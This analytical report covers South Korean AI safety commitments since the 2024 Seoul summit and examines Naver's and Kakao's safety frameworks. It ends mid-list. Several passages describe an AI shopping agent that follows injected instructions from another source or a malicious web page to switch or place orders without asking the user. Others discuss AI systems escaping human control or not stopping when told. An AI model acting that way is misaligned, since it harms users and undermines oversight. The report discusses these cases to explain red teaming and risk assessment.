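# AI safety in South Korea since the 2024 Seoul summit: company frameworks and university research

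## What did companies promise at the 2024 Seoul summit?

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the hosts added innovation and inclusion to that meeting's theme of safety, according to Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*. Governments issued joint declarations in Seoul, and companies made their own promises in two separate texts.

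On 21 May, 16 companies, including two from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about severe risks from the most capable AI systems. On 22 May, 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader text on responsible AI. Naver and Samsung also signed the pledge, as did Kakao, which is not listed as a signatory to the Commitments. All three firms have since published safety policies.

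### The Korean firms and institutions

Naver runs a search engine, an online shopping platform, and payment, content and cloud businesses, with revenue of 12.04 trillion won (about $8.2 billion) in 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver CEO brushes off AI project loss as earnings hit record*. Its main AI model is HyperCLOVA X, a large language model, which is a system that learns to answer questions and write from large amounts of text. Naver also builds smaller related models. 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, listed two from June 2026 for ZDNet Korea: a model tuned for Naver's AI search service, and HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, light enough to run on drones and tactical vehicles. The same month, 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported that the subsidiary Naver Cloud was developing a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters. Parameters are the internal numbers a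 model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough gauge of its size.

Kakao operates KakaoTalk, a messenger with about 50 million users, and builds a family of models called Kanana. They range from 0.9 billion to 155 billion parameters, and by September 2026 Kakao had almost finished training the largest, according to Edaily's *[단독] 카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수…“외부 AI 의존 벗고 서빙비 낮춘다* (2026). The small ones run on users' phones.

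Samsung Electronics introduced its own generative model, Gauss, in 2023, but it also buys AI from other companies. PhoneArena noted in *Galaxy S26 series' trump card has finally leaked* that Samsung had always presented the AI features on its phones as joint work with Google. 김 reported in *삼성전자, 챗GPT 업무에 쓴다…외부 AI 공식 도입* that the company decided in May 2026 to give staff in its devices division access to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude while continuing to develop Gauss.

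Two universities do much of the academic work. KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a public research university for science and engineering, and Seoul National University is the country's leading national university. Their work with Naver extends beyond safety research. Researchers from all three built a model that generates video of Seoul's streets from real road data. The Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a state institute that opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded research institute.

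### The eight commitments

AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The short text groups eight numbered commitments under three headings, called outcomes: companies manage their risks, are accountable for doing so, and are open about it.

The first five commitments cover risk management. Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of a model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They also consider results from outside evaluators and their home government, again as appropriate.

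Commitment II sets the text apart from ordinary corporate principles by requiring each company to set thresholds. A threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, beyond which the company will not develop or release a model without adequate safeguards. For example, a company worried about biological weapons could decide that a model has crossed the threshold if people without training, using the model, complete the main steps of growing a dangerous pathogen in more than a stated share of attempts. A trial could measure this, which matters because the commitment says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. That requirement rules out vague thresholds such as "the model must not be too dangerous". Companies also promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close a model is to a threshold.

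The drafters let each company set its own thresholds, but said these should take into account advice from trusted actors, including home governments, and fit any international agreements those governments had joined. Few such agreements existed. On the last day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, set a goal of developing shared thresholds before the next summit. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists the kinds of severe risk they had in mind: AI that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight.

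Under commitment III, companies explain how they will find and apply mitigations, the measures that keep risk below the threshold. The text names two kinds, securing the weights of unreleased models and changing how the system behaves. Weights are the files that hold a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A common tool for changing behavior, though the Commitments do not mention it, is a guard model, a separate model that checks users' requests or another model's answers for harmful content. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent from household chemicals, the guard model blocks the question before it reaches the chatbot.

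Under Commitment IV, companies set out in advance the process they will follow if a model reaches a risk threshold, and they continue development or release only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the document's strongest sentence, they promise that "in the extreme", when safeguards are not enough, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* paraphrased this as a promise not to develop advanced AI that humans cannot control, if the companies cannot reduce the risks. The actual wording is broader and covers any severe risk for which a company has set a threshold. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because the company that wants to release the model sets the threshold and judges whether the risk stays below it.

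In Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in carrying out the earlier commitments and to follow the developing science and standards. In Commitment VI, the only one on accountability, they promise to maintain internal governance, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide sufficient resources for them.

The last two commitments concern openness. Under commitment VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the first six, except where publication would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home government, which for Naver and Samsung is South Korea's. Commitment VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its models, judging its framework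 and checking that it follows the framework. The words "if at all" mean that a company can satisfy this commitment by explaining that no outsider takes part.

Before the numbered list, the signatories also affirm existing good practices, including cybersecurity, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound, public reports on what a model can and cannot do, and red teaming by both company staff and outsiders. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Such a test might cover a case that Kakao's technology chief, Song Jae-ha, described at the company's 2026 developer conference, as 이 reported in *"쉬운 일은 폰에서" 카카오 AI, GPU 덜 쓰는 '카나나' 전략*. While placing an order for a user, an AI agent receives an instruction from another source to switch products because the item is sold out. The agent should stop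 and ask the user. A red team would word that instruction in many different ways and check whether the agent ever buys the other product without asking.

### The deadline and the later signatories

In the Commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it finds, assesses and reduces the risks of its AI. The framework was meant to show how the company was meeting its promises. Publishing a document by the deadline would not by itself show that Naver or Samsung had included what commitments I to VIII call for.

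Nine of the original 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. On 7 February 2025, just before the deadline, the UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The additions brought the total to 20, but Naver and Samsung remained the only signatories from South Korea, which had co-hosted the summit.

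The signatories also said their approaches "may evolve in the future". A company can change its approach without anyone's consent, but it must give the public an update with its reasons.

### Which models the Commitments cover

Every mention of a model in the Commitments refers only to frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do a wide variety of tasks and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition contains no figure for size or computing power and does not specify who decides which models qualify. Because it compares models with the most advanced ones, a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it two years later without having changed.

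This matters for Korean firms. The usual way to tell whether one model matches another is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which models are scored. A score of 78 might mean that a model solved 78 of 100 arithmetic problems. On a safety benchmark, the score might be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. LG AI Research, a Korean developer that signed the Pledge but not the Commitments, published scores for its K-Exaone 2.5 model in 2026. The model scored 59.21 on a software development test, against 64.03 for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and 78 on a web search test, against 75.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also Chinese. In *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, 이 warned against reading much into these results, since LG had run the tests itself and had chosen DeepSeek's light model for the comparison instead of DeepSeek's best.

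The firms' own statements do not establish how their models compare with the leading ones. According to The Korea Herald's *Kakao readies Kanana 2.5 in push for AI agent platform*, Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shin-a, said in May 2026 that the new Kanana model had less than a tenth of the parameters of the major global models but beat them at the tasks Kakao needs, such as planning. Naver failed to reach the second phase of a government project to build a national AI model, and its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said in February 2026 that the result did not reflect the company's technological competitiveness. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December 2026 that free public AI services, which SK Telecom, Kakao and KT were building on domestic models, had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI. According to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá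 en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026), he also said that the services would rival or even surpass the foreign alternatives at launch. The minister made these claims two weeks before the launch, and even if accurate, the 90% figure is short of "match or exceed".

A Korean signatory could avoid some of its commitments by reading them literally. If its best model trails the leaders, it has no frontier model and so nothing to assess, measure against thresholds or hold back. The promise to publish a framework is harder to avoid, because the company made it by name and with a date. A company can also write a framework before it builds the model that will need it, and thresholds are more useful when set in advance than when picked after seeing the results.

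### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The Pledge came out of the AI Global Forum, a ministerial event on the summit's second day. Its first 14 signatories included six South Korean companies: Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao. The American company Cisco joined in August 2024, according to the text of the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database.

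Its signatories make promises under three headings: responsible development, innovation and equal access to the benefits. The first overlaps with the Commitments. Companies promise to find and evaluate vulnerabilities through internal risk management, use the results of internal tests in further development, and consider outside evaluations "where appropriate", for example by an AI safety institute. They also promise to monitor and respond to safety incidents, which is not in any of the eight numbered commitments. The other two headings go beyond safety and cover joint projects for small companies and start-ups, internships and training, support for developing countries, and AI services for socially vulnerable people.

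The Pledge sets no thresholds or deadline, and it does not commit companies to withholding a model or publishing a framework. But its promises extend beyond frontier AI. They cover a Kanana model small enough to run on a phone, which the Commitments would not cover even if Kakao had signed them.

Kakao is linked to the Commitments indirectly, through the Pledge. The Pledge's signatories recognise the Commitments, along with a United Nations resolution and an international code of conduct, and say that they will work toward responsible development "in line with these initiatives". This endorses the initiatives' general direction, but it would be a stretch to read it as a promise by Kakao to set thresholds, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of missing the Paris deadline.

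Neither text sets penalties or appoints anyone to check compliance. The Commitments are explicitly voluntary, and Lee Jong-ho, then South Korea's science minister, called the Pledge "a voluntary commitment" when he announced it. There was already some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's safety institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at Bletchley. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

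## How does Naver judge whether an AI system is safe to release?

Naver has published two frameworks for judging whether an AI system is safe to release. At the Seoul summit, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, promised safety guidelines in June, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Naver (2024) issued its AI Safety Framework, which it now calls ASF Beta, on 17 June 2024, and Naver (2026) published ASF 2.0 on 7 July 2026. Under ASF Beta, staff start from an AI system and ask whether it could escape human control or help someone do serious harm, while under ASF 2.0 they start from a service, such as search or shopping, and ask whom it could hurt and how badly. Naver listed the findings that would stop a release in ASF Beta but lists none in ASF 2.0.

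### The two risks in ASF Beta

Naver sorted the dangers people worry about into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". In the Korean edition, Naver (2024) described it more plainly as people no longer being able to influence AI systems. Automation with today's AI falls outside this definition. For example, a company that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot has not lost control, because it can still switch the chatbot off.

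In Korean, Naver also wrote that this risk does not rise steadily as systems perform better, although some people believe it could appear once systems become advanced enough. In English, it treated the link between capability and risk as something to check. Naver offered no evidence for the Korean claim, but the claim is a reason for regular reviews, because past results are less useful for predicting a danger that could appear abruptly than one that grows gradually.

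Misuse covers applying AI in dangerous fields, with biochemical weapons as the main example, or using a system against its intended purpose. According to the Korean text, this risk exists however advanced the system is. That seems right for scams and disinformation, which take little skill, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a weak model can provide little useful information about them.

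Naver gave each risk its own tool, a "risk assessment scale" for loss of control and a "risk assessment matrix" for misuse.

### When Naver reviews a system for loss of control

Naver divided AI by technical level into hyperscale, frontier and future AI, and the level determines how often it plans to evaluate a system. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist soon, and Naver set a goal of evaluating it every three months. Hyperscale AI, as very large models are commonly called in Korea, has no evaluation cycle. Naver put off deciding how often to evaluate future AI until it knows what such systems can do.

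Naver's frontier AI label leads to a review every quarter, while its hyperscale label leads to none. In a post of 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) applied both labels to HyperCLOVA X, calling it "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model. Since Naver chose to call the model frontier AI, the fair reading is that the quarterly review applied to it.

Naver also evaluates a system if its performance rises sixfold, without waiting for the quarter to end. Performance is hard to express as a multiple (a model that scores 30 out of 100 on a benchmark can never score six times as much), so Naver suggested the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure.

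If the computing power behind a company's best model grew fivefold a year, it would take ln 6 / ln 5, or about 1.11 years, to reach the sixfold growth that sets off this second trigger. By then, a little over 13 months, Naver would already have carried out four quarterly reviews, and computing power would have grown only about 1.5 times from one review to the next. For steady growth to reach sixfold within a single quarter, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 6^4, or 1,296, a year.

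So the sixfold rule matters only when there is a sudden jump. Such jumps happen because companies typically use a model for a while and then replace it with a much larger one. If Naver reviewed its model in January and in February finished a successor trained with eight times the computing power, the rule would bring the next review forward from April to February. The rule would not trigger an early review for a system that becomes more capable by other means. For example, giving a model a web browser and a payment account greatly changes what it can do but takes hardly any extra training.

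The larger gap is that Naver used the scale to set how often it planned to review systems, but described no test for loss of control, no result that would count as failing, and no action to take after a failure.

### What the matrix decides

The matrix is closer to a release rule. Staff ask whether the system serves a general or special purpose and whether its need for safeguards is low or high. The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

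| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Release the system, then monitor it | Withhold it until further safeguards reduce the risk |
| Special | Open it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

A special purpose is one in a field where AI could do serious harm. The English edition's example, "biochemical weaponization", is almost certainly a translation error. Combined with the table, it would mean that Naver makes a weapons tool available to authorised users. The Korean text refers to developing biochemical substances, as a vaccine laboratory might do. Naver's press release of 17 June 2024 likewise describes systems for "biochemical material development" that only people with specific qualifications may use.

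For general systems, staff must also block abilities that belong to special fields, so a public chatbot should not be able to do what the vaccine laboratory's tool can do. Safeguards may be technical, such as retraining the model, or policy-based, such as restricting its use. Naver wrote that it should release a system that needs safeguards only if they have proved effective, and should keep monitoring it afterwards.

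The strictest outcome, "do not release", is not necessarily permanent. Naver called the case theoretical, and its press release described a softer rule under which systems that need extensive safeguards, whatever their purpose, stay unreleased until further work has reduced the risk enough. This may be consistent with the matrix if good safeguards lower the remaining need from high to low. A special system would then move one column to the left and become available to authorised users, and no system would be banned permanently.

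Naver set no measure for a low or high need and did not specify what would prove a safeguard effective, so release decisions depend on the judgment of the people it assigned to make them. Staff from several departments discussed risks in the Future AI Center, which Naver had set up in January 2024. The center reported directly to the chief executive and had about 100 members under Ha Jung-woo, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. A risk management working group then chose which issues to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

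### How ASF 2.0 starts from the service

Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, presented ASF 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July 2026. He said the task had grown from making a single model safe to designing safe services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). Naver uses the name On-Service AI for its strategy of building AI into search, shopping and its other existing products.

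A team applying ASF 2.0 begins with a grid of nine kinds of risk. The grid pairs each of three groups Naver wants to protect with each of three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. The groups are users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem", which Naver does not define but which presumably includes the merchants and creators who depend on its platform. If a shopping agent pays twice for the same order, the team would file the problem under users and economic value. If an AI search summary wrongly reports that a restaurant has closed, the restaurant's lost income would go under the ecosystem and economic value.

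Each of the nine cells contains only the names of its row and column, and Naver describes the grid as a starting point for choosing which risks to review. Some cells would be harder to fill than others. For example, it is hard to picture how to protect the physical safety of an ecosystem, and Naver discusses physical safety only for users and the public in the accompanying text.

The team then uses an impact matrix to decide how much care the service needs.

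| Kind of service | Expected impact | Naver's rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special domain | High | High risk | Assesses impact before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards |
| Special domain | Low | Notable risk | Sets suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad scope | High | Notable risk | Sets safety measures in advance, allowing for many kinds of use |
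| General domain, narrow scope | Low | Low risk | Sets safety measures, then responds to problems and makes improvements after launch |

In ASF Beta, "special" referred to fields such as biochemistry, where an AI system's abilities could be dangerous. In ASF 2.0, it refers to the areas where companies use high-impact AI, a legal category in the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on AI. Whether a service counts as special now depends on that law rather than on Naver's own view of which abilities are dangerous.

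A general service also cannot be rated above "notable risk", the middle level, however much harm it might do. Naver's table pairs broad scope with high impact and narrow scope with low impact, so it has no row for the other two combinations. The accompanying text puts any general service with high expected impact at the middle level, so a narrow one with high impact would probably go there too. Naver gives no instruction for a broad service with low impact.

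After using the matrix, staff carry out a safety evaluation, checking from several angles whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. Naver uses the results to decide whether the service meets its safety standards. This is the closest thing to a release test in ASF 2.0, but Naver does not publish the standards in the document or commit to withholding a service that fails them. After launch, Naver continues to evaluate the service and collect user feedback. It also promises clear notices where people could mistake AI-generated material for the real thing.

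### Who reviews a service, and who can stop it

Naver reviews its AI services day to day through a consultation process called CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations), which it introduced in 2022. Naver's annual *Integrated Report 2025* (2026) describes the steps. While a team is developing an AI service, reviewers examine it from an outsider's point of view and list possible problems, drawing on public concerns and Naver's ethics principles. They then consider what could be improved, taking into account practical limits, the scope for abuse and advice from outside experts. The team makes the changes, and the reviewers follow up and document the case for others at the company.

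CHEC 2.0 adds safety to the ethical questions and covers a service from planning until after launch. Naver had already used CHEC 2.0 before publishing ASF 2.0. Lee reported that staff applied it to AI Tab from design to launch. AI Tab, a conversational search service that Naver unveiled in June 2026, is a demanding case because it can take a user from a question to a booking or a payment. Neither ASF 2.0 nor the integrated report describes what the reviewers found in AI Tab or what the team changed.

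AI services also go through Naver's ordinary launch check, which is not specific to AI safety and covers legal problems, reputation and likely complaints. Staff check routine launches themselves. Launches that affect many users go on to a meeting of policy and risk managers, and the most sensitive ones go to a larger meeting that includes the legal department. Naver reviewed more than 1,000 launches in this way in 2025, including AI Briefing, which puts AI summaries in search results.

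ASF 2.0 assigns responsibility in three layers. The teams that build and run services carry out the framework. The second layer is the AI Safety Center, with a risk management working group, in the office of the chief responsibility officer. Yoo Bongseok has held that post since 1 February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. The top layer, the board's risk management committee, makes final decisions.

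Naver dates the center to March 2026 in ASF 2.0, but in the integrated report it counted the center's creation among its results for 2025 and described March 2026 as the month when it expanded and reorganised the center.

One advantage of the new arrangement is that the AI Safety Center works only on safety, in an office that does not build products. The Future AI Center was responsible for both advancing AI technology and making it safer, and those aims can conflict when a launch date approaches. Another advantage is that the board committee, which makes the final decision, is independent of the business's management. Its three members, as Naver listed them at the end of March 2026, were all independent directors.

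Naver does not specify which findings must go to the board, or whether the center can stop a launch that a service team wants. Its chart might look the same whether the center had a veto or could only advise. Naver describes the center as independent but also says it guides and supports the teams, and the C in CHEC stands for consultation.

### One assistant under both frameworks

A general assistant that is open to everyone might help with homework, recipes and travel. During testing, staff might discover that it also gives accurate answers to questions about growing a dangerous pathogen.

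ASF Beta's loss-of-control scale would contribute little here. Naver reviews the model behind the assistant every quarter if it counts as frontier AI, but giving a person the instructions they asked for is not a loss of control. The matrix is the right tool, and under it Naver withholds the assistant because it has a general purpose and a high need for safeguards. Staff might retrain the model to refuse such questions and add a guard model to catch the ones that get through. They then have to judge whether these safeguards work. If a question reworded in another language still produces the instructions, the safeguards have not proved effective and Naver continues to withhold the assistant.

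Naver would treat a version for vaccine researchers differently because it has a special purpose. Naver could offer it to authorised laboratories if the need for safeguards were low, but would not release it if the need were high.

Under ASF 2.0, staff would first place the danger in the grid. A pathogen could infect members of society, so the danger belongs under their life and physical safety. Unless the assistant is legally classed as high-impact AI, it is in the general domain. Its broad scope and high possible impact make it a "notable" risk, so Naver must set safety measures in advance that suit a service with many uses. The matrix requires an impact assessment before launch only in the special domain, though elsewhere in the document Naver promises such assessments in general terms. The team consults the AI Safety Center through CHEC 2.0, and a safety evaluation follows.

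The team might build the same refusals and filters under ASF 2.0 as under ASF Beta, but the frameworks differ when the filters turn out to be weak. ASF Beta allows release only if the risk has fallen far enough. For a notable risk, the matrix in ASF 2.0 requires only that Naver put measures in place before release. A sensible manager would still delay the launch, and Naver may well have internal standards that require it. But if the company launched anyway, outsiders could not point to a sentence in ASF 2.0 that it had broken.

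ASF 2.0 has no outcome that would limit the researchers' version to authorised users. Naver would class the tool as general unless it falls into an area the law defines as high-impact. If only a few laboratories used it, its narrow scope would count in favour of lighter treatment, although the knowledge in it might be more dangerous than anything in the public assistant. Its high expected impact should still keep it at the middle level, where it would face much the same requirement as the homework helper.

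Some protection would come from the model itself. Naver's integrated report outlines a separate safety policy for HyperCLOVA X, which covers nine kinds of bad answer, including false information, privacy leaks, harmful content and pretending to be human. Naver trains the model on safe, accurate answers written by workers and on their comparisons of alternative answers. Filters then check its output in real time. So Naver still works on the safety of the model, whatever ASF 2.0 emphasizes. But training HyperCLOVA X to refuse a question doesn't affect models from other companies, which a service can also include.

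### Do Naver's reasons justify what it left out?

ASF 2.0 has no loss-of-control category, quarterly review, sixfold trigger or "do not release" outcome. It also lacks the rule to withhold a general system until safeguards have reduced the risk. It does not mention biological weapons, and the word "frontier" appears only once, in a description of the 2024 framework. Naver writes that it based the new list of risks on the misuse risks in ASF Beta, but it does not say what happened to the loss-of-control risks.

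Losing the "withhold" rule probably matters more than losing the ban. Naver had called the ban theoretical, but several times a year a company may have to withhold a product until it is safe enough.

Naver says it introduced the new framework because its services now use AI throughout and combine several models, and because the law has changed. It adds that services are turning into agents, which act for users within limits the users set.

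Examining whole services makes sense because they can combine several models. Suppose one model summarises web pages and another places orders. Each may pass its own tests, but together they could place orders by following instructions in a malicious page. When Naver buys a model that another company trained, testing the finished service may be the most useful thing it can do. Checking individual models is still just as important, because a dangerous ability in one widely used model reaches every service built on it, and a single check can catch what twenty service teams would each have to find for themselves. Naver also still builds models, including a larger HyperCLOVA X that its cloud subsidiary was developing in June 2026.

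The Korean text of ASF Beta defined an AI system as including both models and services, and its matrix cells rate the risk of an "AI service". Naver could therefore have added the new grid and the impact matrix while keeping the old outcomes, and it seems to have briefly planned something like that. In its integrated report, Naver printed the ASF Beta matrix, including the "do not release" outcome, next to a new process for judging services by their breadth and impact. It presented this process as a more concrete version of the 2024 framework. Naver released the report on 25 June 2026, according to *1 Trillion Won by 2030… Naver's Bold Bet on Its AI Ecosystem* (Kim, 2026). Twelve days later, it published ASF 2.0 without the old matrix.

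Omitting loss of control from ASF 2.0 is hard to justify for agents, because a system that plans and acts for its user raises more concern about control than a chatbot that only answers. Naver's old definition of loss of control, the disempowerment of humanity, was arguably little help here, since checking a shopping agent for that every three months would serve little purpose. But Naver could have narrowed the definition to cover whether an agent stays within its instructions, accepts correction and stops when told to. ASF 2.0 instead treats an unauthorised purchase as a matter of the user's economic value, which correctly describes the damage but doesn't address whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

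Naver tied the special domain to a legal category because of the AI Basic Act. Naver does not claim that the law required it to drop anything, and a company can keep voluntary rules that go further than the law.

The reasons Naver gives in ASF 2.0 support what it added to the framework but do not explain what it left out. A stronger argument would have been that its models are too far behind the leading ones to threaten human control, and that it would restore the reviews if this changed. Readers could have checked the claim against benchmark results, but it would have been awkward for a company that had called its model frontier AI two years earlier.

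### Does ASF Beta still apply?

The omissions would matter less if the 2024 framework still applied alongside the new one. Naver has not publicly clarified whether it does, and the evidence is mixed.

In August 2026 Naver's website still hosted ASF Beta in Korean and English, and someone had edited the files. Their covers name the AI Safety Center as the document's manager, but that center did not exist in June 2024, and the line is absent from the English text that Naver (2024) posted on 7 August 2024. The edit missed the governance chapter, which still gives the Future AI Center as the place where staff discuss risks. The files don't carry the name "Beta" or a notice that a newer version exists, so someone who found one through a search engine would take it for current policy.

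The rest of the evidence suggests that ASF 2.0 replaced ASF Beta. On 13 August 2026 Naver's AI safety page presented ASF 2.0 as the company's framework. The page mentioned ASF Beta only as something the new version builds on, and offered no download of it. The version number also suggests a replacement, as does the word "Beta", which software companies use for a trial version that a finished one will replace. In ASF 2.0 Naver refers to ASF Beta in the past tense and describes a single framework that it has refined since 2024.

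Most likely, then, ASF 2.0 has replaced ASF Beta as the policy that staff follow, and Naver has simply not taken down the old files or marked them as superseded. This is an inference, which Naver could confirm or correct by stating which policy applies. The answer matters because the two documents treat the pathogen assistant differently. If ASF Beta still applies, Naver has promised to hold the assistant back until its safeguards work. Otherwise, that promise lapsed in July 2026 without an announcement.

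### What Naver has published about its results

Whichever framework applies, the quarterly reviews would be the obvious evidence of how Naver uses it. If Naver began them when it published ASF Beta, it should have completed about eight by July 2026. Neither ASF 2.0 nor the six pages on AI safety in the integrated report mentions one. Naver may have carried out the reviews without publishing the results, or it may never have started them.

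The published safety result that can be traced to Naver is older than both frameworks. In April 2024, Naver's technical report on HyperCLOVA X gave the model the highest harmlessness score among those it compared, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. Naver chose the competitors and ran the comparison, and all the models in it are long out of date. Also in April 2024, Naver invited outsiders to attack language models at a public event covering seven subjects, which ranged from cyberattacks to bias but did not include biological weapons. That August, Naver reported that its red team regularly tested HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence and copyright, but gave no scores.

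In ASF 2.0, Naver promises to report regularly on its safety activities and their outcomes, through publications such as an AI Safety Progress Report. Its AI safety page had no such report five weeks later, but it was too soon to call the promise broken. The first report will be a good indication of how much Naver intends to disclose. A useful report would name the services Naver reviewed, describe the tests and state how often a review delayed or changed a launch.

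Naver already publishes figures of this kind for older technology. In the integrated report, it says its systems blocked 88% of harmful comments in 2025, up from 86% in 2024, and sets a target of 90% for 2026. The report's AI safety pages contain no comparable figure. Their targets for 2026 are tasks, including building and operating a framework for evaluating the safety of AI services. Release decisions under ASF 2.0 depend on this evaluation.

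## What does Kakao's safety policy require, and how is it applied?

Kakao announced its safety policy, the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI), at its developer conference in October 2024. The company had not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so it had not promised to produce such a policy. Kakao ASI is a guideline for managing an AI system's risks during design, testing, release and later updates. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*, it has three parts: ethical principles, a repeating cycle for handling risks, and a chain of decision-makers.

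Kakao issued nine ethical principles in March 2023, before its safety policy, and added a tenth in autumn 2024. Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), an annual report on technology ethics, ranks them in three tiers. Social ethics is at the top, followed by inclusiveness and human rights. The bottom tier has seven more specific principles: non-discrimination, transparency, security and safety, privacy, user protection, preparation for unintended social effects, and user autonomy.

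The new principle is user autonomy. Kakao promises to try to prevent people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy or come to harm, citing cases in which overdependence on flawed technology had threatened lives. Of Kakao's principles, this is the closest to the loss-of-control risk in Naver's 2024 framework, but it concerns lonely users who cannot stop using a chatbot.

### Sorting risks by who causes them

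Staff apply the principles by identifying, assessing and responding to risks. They repeat these three steps throughout a system's life, so a service that has already passed goes through them again when the team changes its model.

When staff identify a risk, they also classify it by its source. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, a chapter of its online technical guide, defines a risk as technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a person does. For example, a chatbot inventing a medicine's dosage would be a technical risk, while a user asking it for a fake nude picture of a classmate would be an ethical one. Human causes include carelessness as well as malice, so an engineer accidentally leaving customers' phone numbers in the training data would also be an ethical risk.

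Separating harms caused by AI systems from harms caused by people helps staff choose a response. Engineers can retrain a model that invents dosages, but careless handling of data calls for better procedures. The distinction is less useful when a person and an AI system cause harm together, as when someone hides an instruction in a web page and a shopping agent follows it. Filing that case under either heading could lead staff to fix only part of the problem.

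The classification also does not distinguish risks by severity. A rude answer and instructions for making a nerve agent could both count as technical risks. Kakao writes that it assesses each risk by its characteristics and then sets priorities, but the guide has no scale for doing so.

### Who approves a release

Kakao's AI Safety team runs the risk cycle, shares its findings and keeps Kakao ASI up to date. The enterprise risk management committee, which has handled risks across the company since December 2022, reviews and agrees on the assessment and decides which matters need the executives' attention. Executives give final approval to release a model once its assessment is complete.

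Kakao is clearer than Naver about this last step because it names the people who must approve a release. But they are managers who are also responsible for growth and launch dates, unlike the independent directors on Naver's board committee.

The AI Safety team has a similar problem. Kakao created it in April 2024 inside Kanana X, the unit in charge of its AI services, so the people who checked the services worked for the organisation that wanted to launch them. Reviewers who sit near the developers hear about a product early, but this arrangement makes the risk committee, which is outside Kanana X, the most important check in the process.

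Individual services are reviewed by AI Guardians, a task force of staff from AI Safety, law, privacy, security, public affairs and communications. Before launching an assistant that summarises group chats, for example, a team would ask the task force for a review and receive comments and safety test results. If the tests showed that the assistant repeated a bank account number to someone who joined the chat later, the team would fix the fault. The task force would then send its final opinion to the executives.

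### The checklist for the whole group

Kakao ASI applies to Kakao itself. A separate procedure, the Core Checklist for Safe AI, also covers affiliates such as KakaoBank and the taxi-hailing company Kakao Mobility. It began as a self-assessment tool with 63 questions, which Kakao tried out internally and then reduced to seven subjects, including bias and transparency. The questions follow four stages of development:

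1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. building the model or service
4. operating and monitoring it

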